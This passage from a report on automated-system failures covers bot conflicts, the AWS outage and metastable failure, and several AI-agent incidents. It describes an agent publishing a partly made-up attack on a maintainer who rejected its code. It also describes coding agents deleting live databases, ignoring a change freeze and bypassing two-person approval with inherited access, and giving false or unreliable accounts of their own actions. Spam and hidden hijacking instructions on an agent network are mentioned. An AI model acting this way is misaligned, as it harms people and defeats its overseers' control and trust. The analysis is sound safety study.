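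The approval process examines bots one at a time, as Knight Capital's and the stock exchanges' checks did with trading programs, so it is poorly suited to finding conflicts such as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. Such conflicts were resolved because someone eventually noticed and knew whom to tell. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem. Geiger and Halfaker argue that researchers should treat a bot and its developer as one unit, because the developer answers for the bot, fixes it and negotiates with other developers.

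Wikipedia can tolerate taking two or more years to resolve a problem because bad edits are easy to undo and old versions are always available, whereas Knight Capital could not restore its trading account to an earlier state.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

Early in 2026, AI agents began to appear in large numbers on platforms that had no such system. Many ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers and give it a personality. Operators needed no approval, trial or public name to set one up.

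One of these agents, MJ Rathbun, used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 10 February 2026 it proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) notes that the proposal answered an issue labelled "Good first issue", a label for easy problems suited to new contributors.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, closed the proposal. The project required a person to take part in any new code and to show that they understood it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched his record and personal information and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The agent accused him of prejudice against AI, called him a hypocrite because he had contributed speed improvements himself, and attributed his decision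 to insecurity and fear of competition. Some of the details were made up. The agent linked to the post from the GitHub discussion, and later apologised there and on its blog.

Shambaugh then used GitHub's records to plot the agent's activity. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack 8 hours in. A person could hardly have kept up that schedule. But the operator could have ordered the attack at any point by sending the agent a single sentence.

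The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that Shambaugh published, they described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. They checked on it with short questions and, when it mentioned a comment on its work, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but from the context they almost certainly left out a "not".

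The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. The operator's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, defend free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. The operator may have written these combative lines, or the agent may have gradually added them itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, which covers both possibilities. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent throughout.

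These odds are reasonable, but they come from the person the agent attacked and rest partly on an unverifiable statement by the operator, who had an obvious motive to play down their own part. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* points out that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

If the agent did act by itself, this was a single-agent failure with a familiar cause: the program had more authority than its task required. It did not need permission to publish essays about people in order to fix bugs, and the operator could have kept its posts as drafts until someone had read them. Shambaugh was more worried about what other programs might do with the post. For instance, an AI agent screening job applications might find it and report that he was prejudiced. This is speculation, but if it happened,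 the single-agent failure would become an interaction failure, and Shambaugh would probably never learn why he had not got the job.

Shambaugh writes that no central actor could have shut down agents like this one, which is true of the program on the operator's computer. But he also writes that the agent posted its code, comments and blog through GitHub, so GitHub could probably have silenced it by suspending one account, at least until the operator opened another.

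### Who was posting on Moltbook

The operator said that MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened shortly before the attack. Agents post and comment there, and vote on one another's posts. Shambaugh reports that an agent needed only an X account to join, which could be unverified.

People were active on Moltbook, so the site did not show what thousands of agents do when left alone together. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of "clearly human activity" there. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity came from people posing as agents, but adds that it is unclear whether they had prompted an agent or acted more directly.

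*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate posts by autonomous agents from posts by accounts under human influence. The study sorted 226,938 posts into 158 groups by meaning and compared how much of each group came from each kind of account. In several groups, all of the posts came from the human-influenced accounts, so those topics reflected people's ideas rather than what agents talk about among themselves.

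The agents also interacted less than the site's format suggests. The researchers drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first commented on the second's post. Only 742 of the 68,207 links, or about 1%, were reciprocated, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human networks.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found some behaviour that looks social. The agents posted more after other accounts voted for their posts, and their later posts moved away from their declared personalities. Hostile posts early in a discussion made later replies more hostile, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped replying. If people were steering many of these accounts, some of the response to votes may have come from them rather than from the agents.

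Human influence also varies in form, since a person may type a post, prompt an agent to write it, or set up an agent's file once and leave. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that Moltbook's agents were not fully autonomous, because files written by people set their beliefs, personalities and posting rules. Some of these files probably left agents far more freedom than others. People also deliberately misused the site by getting around its check that accounts were agents and using accounts to send spam and hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents. A bot approval process would have given someone a reason to check those accounts before they posted.

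*Form Without Function* (2026) separates agent behaviour that changes with a platform's instructions from behaviour that does not, which is a more useful division than the one between agents and people. When Moltbook changed its instructions to agents, the number of posts, comments and votes changed, and so did the amount of spam. Hard limits altered behaviour overnight, while the agents mostly ignored mild advice. Their flattering tone and their similar vocabulary and identities stayed the same under all the instructions, so the study attributes these traits to the underlying language models.

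A platform can therefore fix some problems by changing its rules, as Wikipedia does by limiting editing speed. But rule changes can't fix the similarity between agents, a form of correlated behaviour that persisted even though thousands of different people had written the agents' personality files.

### New rules for agents

By November 2025, before the agent MJ Rathbun arrived, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* already restricted the use of generative AI. One rule banned posting a language model's output as comments, so the agent's reply to Shambaugh broke it. Shambaugh responded on GitHub that the project would adapt its policies as AI became more capable and reliable.

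Other projects took an interest in matplotlib's policy. On the NuttX mailing list (2026), Matteo Golin called a vote on 23 February on whether the open-source operating system project should adopt it almost word for word. Another participant proposed softer wording that would let the project ban people for low-value automated contributions but allow good automated contributions.

Several open-source projects now have written policies on AI agents, and they draw the line in different places.

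| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| NumPy's *AI Policy* | An agent may not submit code by itself, and a person must check any generated code first |
| silx's *Policy on generative AI* | The same, and contributors may not use AI on easy issues |
| The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* | No contributions by agents, but the project's own conventional automation may continue |
| webpack's *AI Usage Policy* | Any tool, provided that a person reviews the result and takes full responsibility |

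silx explains the rule about easy issues by saying that they are meant for people to learn from, so an agent's solution wastes one even if the code is perfect. This is also the best defence of Shambaugh's decision, since the agent had picked such an issue.

Wikipedia had less need for a new rule on agents, because an AI agent that edits articles by itself already counts as an unapproved bot under the existing bot rule. Its editors have been more concerned with text that people paste in from chatbots. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete pages without the usual week of discussion if a language model had obviously written them and nobody had reviewed them.

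All these rules work only if someone recognises an agent. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise because its profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emojis, a running joke among OpenClaw's users. An agent that had a plain profile and behaved more politely might have passed for a human beginner. Wikipedia deals with this by requiring each bot to have a labelled account and a known operator, and some proposals for agent identifiers would extend that idea to the rest of the internet. Without such identifiers, a maintainer who closes an agent's proposal may be able to complain only to the agent, because its operator is unknown.

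## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, owned all the programs that failed on 19 October 2025, so it knew who operated them, but it still needed more than 14 hours to recover.

AWS rents out servers, storage and databases, so a fault in its systems can take down products whose users don't know they depend on Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Was AI behind AWS outage?* reported that the outage affected more than a thousand websites and apps, including Slack, Snapchat and Pinterest. The messaging app Signal failed for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

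AWS's unusually detailed post-incident report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, dates the outage from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The original fault, a missing network address, lasted for 2 hours and 37 minutes, or about 18% of that time, and its after-effects accounted for the rest.

### The Planner and the Enactors

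Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, to look up the numerical addresses of the machines behind a name. If the record for a name is empty, programs cannot find the machines, even when the machines are working.

AWS's customers and many of AWS's own systems use a database service called DynamoDB. Its hundreds of thousands of DNS records point to load balancers, the machines that spread incoming requests over many servers. Load balancers fail and AWS adds new ones all the time, so it uses two kinds of program to keep the records up to date.

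The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each address and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one copy fails.

Each Enactor picks up the latest plan and checks, once, that this plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the list of addresses, retrying whenever another Enactor is updating the same address. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own.

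### How the address record became empty

The fault was a race condition between two Enactors, called A and B here. This timeline uses invented plan numbers but follows the order of events in AWS's report.

| Step | What happened | Rule that the program followed | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A picked up plan 100 and found it newer than plan 99 | Check the plan before starting | 99 |
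| 2 | A ran into unusually long delays at several addresses and kept trying | Retry until the update succeeds | 99 |
| 3 | The Planner wrote plans 101 to 150 | Keep the plans current | 99 |
| 4 | Enactor B picked up plan 150 and quickly applied it everywhere | Apply the latest plan | 150 |
| 5 | B began its clean-up | Delete plans that are much older | 150 |
| 6 | A finally reached the main address and applied plan 100 | Finish the list | 100 |
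| 7 | B's clean-up deleted plan 100 | Delete plans that are much older | None |

At step 7 the main address lost all its numerical addresses at once. A's check at step 1 was correct when it was made, but out of date by step 6. B's clean-up was also reasonable, since a plan 50 versions old should not have been in use anywhere. Neither Enactor would have emptied the record alone, so this was an interaction failure, even though both were copies of one program with one owner and one goal.

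Either of two small changes would probably have prevented the outage. A could have repeated its check immediately before each update, or the clean-up could have skipped any plan still in use. With the second change alone, DynamoDB would have run on an old list of load balancers for a while, a much smaller problem than having no list.

The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying the Planner's new plans. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one, but not against a state that blocked them all. This particular race could not have occurred with a single Enactor.

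At 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failure, engineers identified the DNS record as the source of the outage. By 1:15 they had made temporary fixes that let some internal services reach the database, and had repaired internal tools they needed to continue the recovery. They restored the DNS records at 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes.

### After the database came back

By then, the DynamoDB outage had also disrupted EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages EC2's physical machines and holds a lease on each one, a temporary claim that it renews every few minutes by checking the machine's state. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out during the two and a half hours without it. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without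 a lease.

When the database returned, the manager tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished, and the manager then queued another. It was working at full capacity but making no progress, even though the original fault was gone. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several remedies before finding one that worked. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

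This led to another backlog in the Network Manager, the program that sends new virtual servers the network configuration they need to communicate. It had hours of delayed configurations to send out and fell behind from 6:21, so customers could start servers that had no working connection. It caught up at 10:36.

The late configurations then disrupted the Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads customers' traffic over their servers. Its health-check program tests each server and removes any that fail. The program was now testing new servers before their network configuration had arrived, so they failed one check, passed the next and went in and out of service. This switching overloaded the program and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic response that took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of use, although much of it was healthy. In 2010, trading firms' programs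 had paused to check the data, which similarly removed buyers from the market.

AWS's monitoring detected the load-balancing problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off the safety feature that was automatically removing equipment from service. This brought all the healthy equipment back into service, ending the connection errors and this stage of the outage.

During the outage, callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not log in, wherever in the world they were, because their clusters looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplied account data returned invalid responses. The designers had planned for that system failing to respond, but not for it returning invalid data.

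Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, a new test of the lease-recovery process, and a control that slows incoming work when a queue gets long. The capacity limit is a kind of circuit breaker. Engineers can set it without predicting why the health checks will next go wrong, because removing most of the equipment at once is rarely the right response.

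### Metastable failure

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures in which a system runs normally until a trigger, such as a brief outage or a burst of traffic, overloads it. A feedback loop then keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. AWS does not use the term "metastable failure", but its account of the lease manager fits it well.

Retries are the simplest example. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and handles them in the order they arrive. A program that gets no answer within a second sends its request once more and then gives up. The service cannot detect which senders have stopped waiting, so it processes the abandoned requests too.

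On a normal day, the service receives 600 new requests a second, can handle 1,000, and answers them all quickly. Then it stops for 10 seconds. When it returns, 11,400 requests are waiting: 6,000 new ones and 5,400 retries of requests from the first nine seconds. Clearing them would take 11.4 seconds, but anyone who sends a request now will give up after one second and retry. With a retry for every new request, 1,200 requests arrive each second, and the queue grows by 200 a second for as long as demand stays the same.

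| New requests per second | Waiting after a 10-second stop | Arriving per second once all requests time out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7,600 | 800 | Recovers within 40 seconds |
| 600 | 11,400 | 1,200 | Does not recover |
| 900 | 17,100 | 1,800 | Does not recover, and the queue grows four times as fast |

The service is vulnerable above 500 new requests a second, half its capacity, although it shows no symptoms until something interrupts it. A shorter interruption might do no harm. If the service stopped for half a second, only 300 requests would be waiting, and it would answer them before anyone gave up.

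Engineers have to break the loop, because the original fault has already gone by then. If they discard the queue, the service can answer new requests in time, so the retries stop and the service recovers almost immediately. If they turn away half the new requests, the queue shrinks by 400 requests a second and clears in under half a minute. AWS's engineers did both at 4:14 a.m. by limiting incoming work and restarting the computers.

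Bronson and colleagues argue that the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, is the real cause of such a failure, since many different triggers can lead to the same state. This matters for post-incident reports, because a company that fixes only the race condition has removed one trigger, and the lease manager would collapse again after any other long interruption to the database. Removing the loop can be hard, because it often comes from features that engineers added to make the system more reliable or cheaper. Retrying, for instance, is sensible when one request gets lost. Keeping demand below half of capacity would prevent the failure in the example, but the owner would pay for twice as many servers as it normally uses.

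The AWS engineer Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. These failures seem to be common. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade to them.

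Metastable failures are hard to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small emulated services to work out when a service becomes vulnerable to them. Its worked example is simple, but a company applying the method would have to know how its own programs retry, time out and queue. It may not know this after years of changes by different teams.

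### Automation and the people who repair it

Automation was involved in nearly every part of the AWS outage. The Enactors caused the fault, and the monitoring system detected a later one. Health checks reported healthy servers as broken, and the automatic removal of capacity made the outage worse. The remedy also included more automation.

Courtney Nash found a similar mixture in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024). Nash runs the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, and analysed just under 200 reports involving automation. Automation helped to detect or fix the problem in some incidents, but in others it contributed to the problem, hindered the repair or misled the people doing it. Companies often listed more automation among their planned improvements. People had to step in to resolve about three quarters of the incidents.

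That three-quarters figure comes from published incident reports, so it does not measure how often automation fails. A program that restarts a broken server in two seconds usually prevents an incident, and nobody writes a report. Companies also choose which incidents to publish and how much to admit, and sorting the accounts into roles takes judgment. The study is better evidence that automation can play several roles in one incident than of how often it plays each.

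The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people find such repairs difficult. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft. She wrote that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the system fails.

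Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who has spent years watching a machine run a process may be clumsy at running it by hand. They also lack a feel for what the process has been doing in the last few minutes, which someone at the controls would have. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant often do well because they learned by running the old one manually, a chance their successors never had. Monitoring is no substitute for practice, because people cannot pay attention for long to a screen where almost nothing happens.

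Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice. She suggested simulators and regular periods of manual control, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The lease manager's collapse was such a fault. AWS's engineers found the missing DNS record in 50 minutes, a respectable time, but then spent well over an hour and a half on the collapse, for which they had no procedure. There is no evidence that they had lost skills, and a system of that size may never have been controllable by hand. But they had had no earlier chance to practise, which is the other half of Bainbridge's argument.

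### The outages of November 2026

A year later, several large organisations had outages within a week, and many people suspected a common cause. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* listed 13 services with reported faults from 11 November. Nine organisations confirmed a fault. The other four entries were based on customers' complaints to a tracking site, and two of the banks concerned said their systems were running normally.

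The Microsoft outage of 12 November is the best explained. It cut users off from Exchange Online, the company's email service, for almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* lists four factors from Microsoft's report of 20 November. A software change in July had introduced a defect into the gateway servers, which handle incoming connections. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for routine work. About 15 hours earlier, a routing problem had made an automatic system move traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the same gateway. Then North American demand reached its daily peak.

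The defect had been in use worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used different traffic and weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores (ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* quotes the executive's explanation). Under the combined load, some servers stopped responding, and the traffic system redirected their requests to the others. If all servers are equal, losing 14% of them raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and losing 80% raises it to five times the normal level. More than 80% of the gateway's servers became unresponsive in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

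Waiting traffic overloaded the servers that engineers brought back, and they failed again, as in a metastable failure. The defect was also still present, so reducing the load was not enough. Engineers had to take each server out of the pool, restart it, install the corrected software, restart it again and return it to the pool. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. An internal memo described the response as a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered over several systems and engineers exchanging more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats.

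Microsoft plans to confine future Teams transfers to the affected region, split the gateway into separate pools for different services and prevent recovering servers from being overloaded again (IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026)). These changes loosen the coupling between services. The company also plans to have AI agents help engineers analyse system data. This may make the system easier to understand, but Bainbridge would probably have questioned who will do the analysis when the agents are down.

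### The air traffic ground stop

On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. Radar and radio links had become unreliable at 17 of the agency's 22 regional centres after equipment began receiving about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second (MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). That rate is low, but much of the equipment was old. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. The network became stable once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites, in Arkansas and Texas, whereas AWS's lease manager did not recover when the source of its trouble was gone.

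Investigators agree that a newly installed router in El Dorado, Arkansas, set off the flood of messages, but the FAA and L3Harris disagree about why. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly. A technician who didn't know about the fault "ultimately forced it through", and the messages spread over a backup copper line (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

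The next day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it the vendor's error, said the router was sound, and asked his department's inspector general to investigate (MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*). Both sides have money at stake. L3Harris earns about $1 billion from the FAA for maintaining the network, and Duffy wants $50 billion from Congress to modernise air traffic control. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that Bedford has acknowledged "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. If one badly installed router could disturb 17 centres, the design was partly at fault, whoever made the error in Arkansas.

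### Patches and the rumour of rogue AI

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the whole series of outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems on a much larger scale than before. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that AI models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities in the preceding months. Senator Mark Warner said that this put pressure on companies and agencies to install patches "often all at once".

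The mechanism is plausible. News of a serious flaw prompts thousands of administrators to respond in the same week, so the behaviour of people as well as programs becomes correlated. Administrators also make more mistakes when they have less time for testing.

In mid-November, Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found a public link to an AI-discovered flaw for only one of the outages so far, in an internal network of the National Security Agency. Clayton said that the agency had been installing patches for a vulnerability researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Such flaws do not explain the two largest outages well. The FAA's contractor was replacing a copper line due for retirement, and Microsoft's defect came from a July change that had spread slowly over several weeks. JPMorgan Chase blamed a bug in software on its own hardware,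 and Apple blamed an internal update, but these accounts have too little detail to show whether an AI-discovered flaw was involved.

Some experts thought that so many failures in one week could not be a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called a coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared vendor, update or dependency (Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026)). But calculating the probability requires knowing how many large organisations have an outage in an ordinary week, and people were looking for more outages after the first two. In the same article, Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, though he would not rule it out.

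No evidence supports the claim that rogue AI caused the outages. Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI tools were responsible. Bedford said the day after the ground stop that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*). The closest thing to support was an unnamed industry contact's suggestion, passed on by Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, that AI tools might have overwhelmed older systems.

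Such early denials deserve some suspicion. Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range points out that organisations usually issue them before the investigation is finished (Sunnucks, in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*). In these two cases, however, later accounts describe specific faults that explain what happened without any AI agent. Social media users had also blamed Amazon's adoption of AI for the AWS outage in October 2025. AI coding agents have caused other failures, but the programs that emptied DynamoDB's address record were following fixed rules.

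## AI coding agents that deleted live data

Weld and Etzioni (1994) described this kind of failure about thirty years before companies gave AI agents access to their databases. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they imagined a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. The agent meets the target by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. The instruction did not mention the documents, and people seldom list everything an agent should leave unchanged.

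The paper takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, whatever its orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of this rule that a program could check, and proposed two kinds of constraint.

A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that, if true at the start, must remain true after every action the agent takes. This takes priority over direct orders. In the disk example, the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape. It checks the deletion against the condition and finds a conflict. It can then copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order.

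A weaker constraint, "restore", lets the agent violate a condition while it works but requires the condition to hold again when it finishes. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards. Orders take priority over this constraint, so if the only way to do the job leaves one file uncompressed, the agent still does the job.

Both constraints cover only the changes the agent makes. If some files are supposed to be private and one was already public at the start, the agent does not have to make it private. The check is also quick, which mattered because a program that had to prove every action harmless might never act.

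The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the agent must have complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else may change the world while it works, and every action must have a predictable effect. Weld and Etzioni called weakening the first two assumptions the most important open question. An agent that wrongly believes it is deleting a test copy can check every constraint, find no conflict and delete the real data.

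### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion of its database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the events below follow his account. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026.

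The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, the agent found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

To do this, it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he says he did not know it could also delete storage.

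The agent sent Railway's programming interface (API) a single request to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

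### The argument over the set-up

Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that online opinion went against Crane. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production code. When critics said the agent had too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age.

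That answer is probably true, but it is a weak defence because an agent that can read a file can use any password in it. The critics, though, make the decision sound more deliberate than it was. Crane had put the agent to work in the test environment and did not know what the token could do.

Crane mostly blamed the two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but he cited an earlier case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. He considered Railway's failures worse because they affect every customer with live data there. He also contacted lawyers, although the question of who is liable for an agent's mistake is far from settled.

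In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the engineer Abdelwahab disputes one of Crane's claims, that every Railway token has unlimited authority. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. The token in this incident had access to the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

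Both have a point, because these narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token for the staging environment could not have affected production. But if Crane needed the token to manage the live services' addresses, even one confined to that project might have let a program delete the project's storage.

Railway changed its API so that customers have 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, as they already did on its website. Deletions through the API had been immediate. Railway now also delays deleting the backups. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

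### How much PocketOS lost

Accounts differ on whether PocketOS recovered its data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a collection of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". Baba Aissa says three months of customer data were gone.

Those descriptions match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Abdelwahab says the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". The claim of a complete recovery comes from Railway, but nobody involved seems to have disputed it. The harm was therefore a few days of disruption and a lot of manual work, rather than the permanent loss of three months of bookings.

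Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, so Crane was wrong to think the three-month-old copy was the best one left. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

In a July 2026 case, Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

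### Replit and Amazon's Kiro

In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, a coding agent deleted the production database of the investor and company founder Jason Lemkin. The agent came from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The agent told him that it could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit then began automatically separating customers' development databases from their production ones.

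The role of Amazon's coding tool Kiro in a December 2025 outage is disputed. According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This took one AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Production changes normally needed two people's approval, but the agent had inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the check.

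Amazon rejected the claim that AI was to blame. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically overly broad access settings, and said that any other tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. The two accounts may both be right, because broad access made the deletion possible, but someone or something still had to decide to delete a whole environment to fix a bug. An experienced engineer with the same access might well have chosen a smaller repair.

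### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It quoted several of its rules and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this reply as the agent testifying against itself, and headlines around the world called it a confession.

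A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by continuing the text it has been given. By this point the text contained the rules, the command, the result and a question from an upset owner. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever led to the command. The model has no record of its reasons apart from any notes it wrote while working.

In experiments, models have given false reasons for their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and instead gave plausible arguments for A.

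The PocketOS agent also overstated its violations in its confession. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent did not break that rule as written, although it plainly ignored the rule's purpose. The Replit agent's statement that the database was beyond recovery was false.

Some of what an agent writes after a deletion can be checked. Railway's records can show which token the agent used and what it requested, and Crane has the text of the rules. The agent's account of its motive is less reliable. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* rightly warns readers to be careful with details the chatbot reported about itself. Crane's post offers no explanation other than the agent's own for why a repair in the test environment reached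 live data.

Reruns would provide better evidence. Fish and colleagues edited their pricing agents' plans partway through a simulation and restarted it to see whether the prices changed. An investigator could likewise run the same model 100 times in a copy of the PocketOS system, then label the volume "production" and run it another 100 times. A mistaken belief about the volume would be a good explanation only if the deletions stopped.

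### Permissions and backups

Some safeguards work regardless of why an agent acts. The PocketOS deletion happened only because several things went wrong in a row, and stopping any one of them would have prevented the loss or shortened it.

| What went wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping tokens out of files that the agent can read, or making them expire quickly |
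| The token could delete storage | A token that can only change web addresses |
| The token worked on production | A token that works only in the test environment |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Approval by a person, or a delay |
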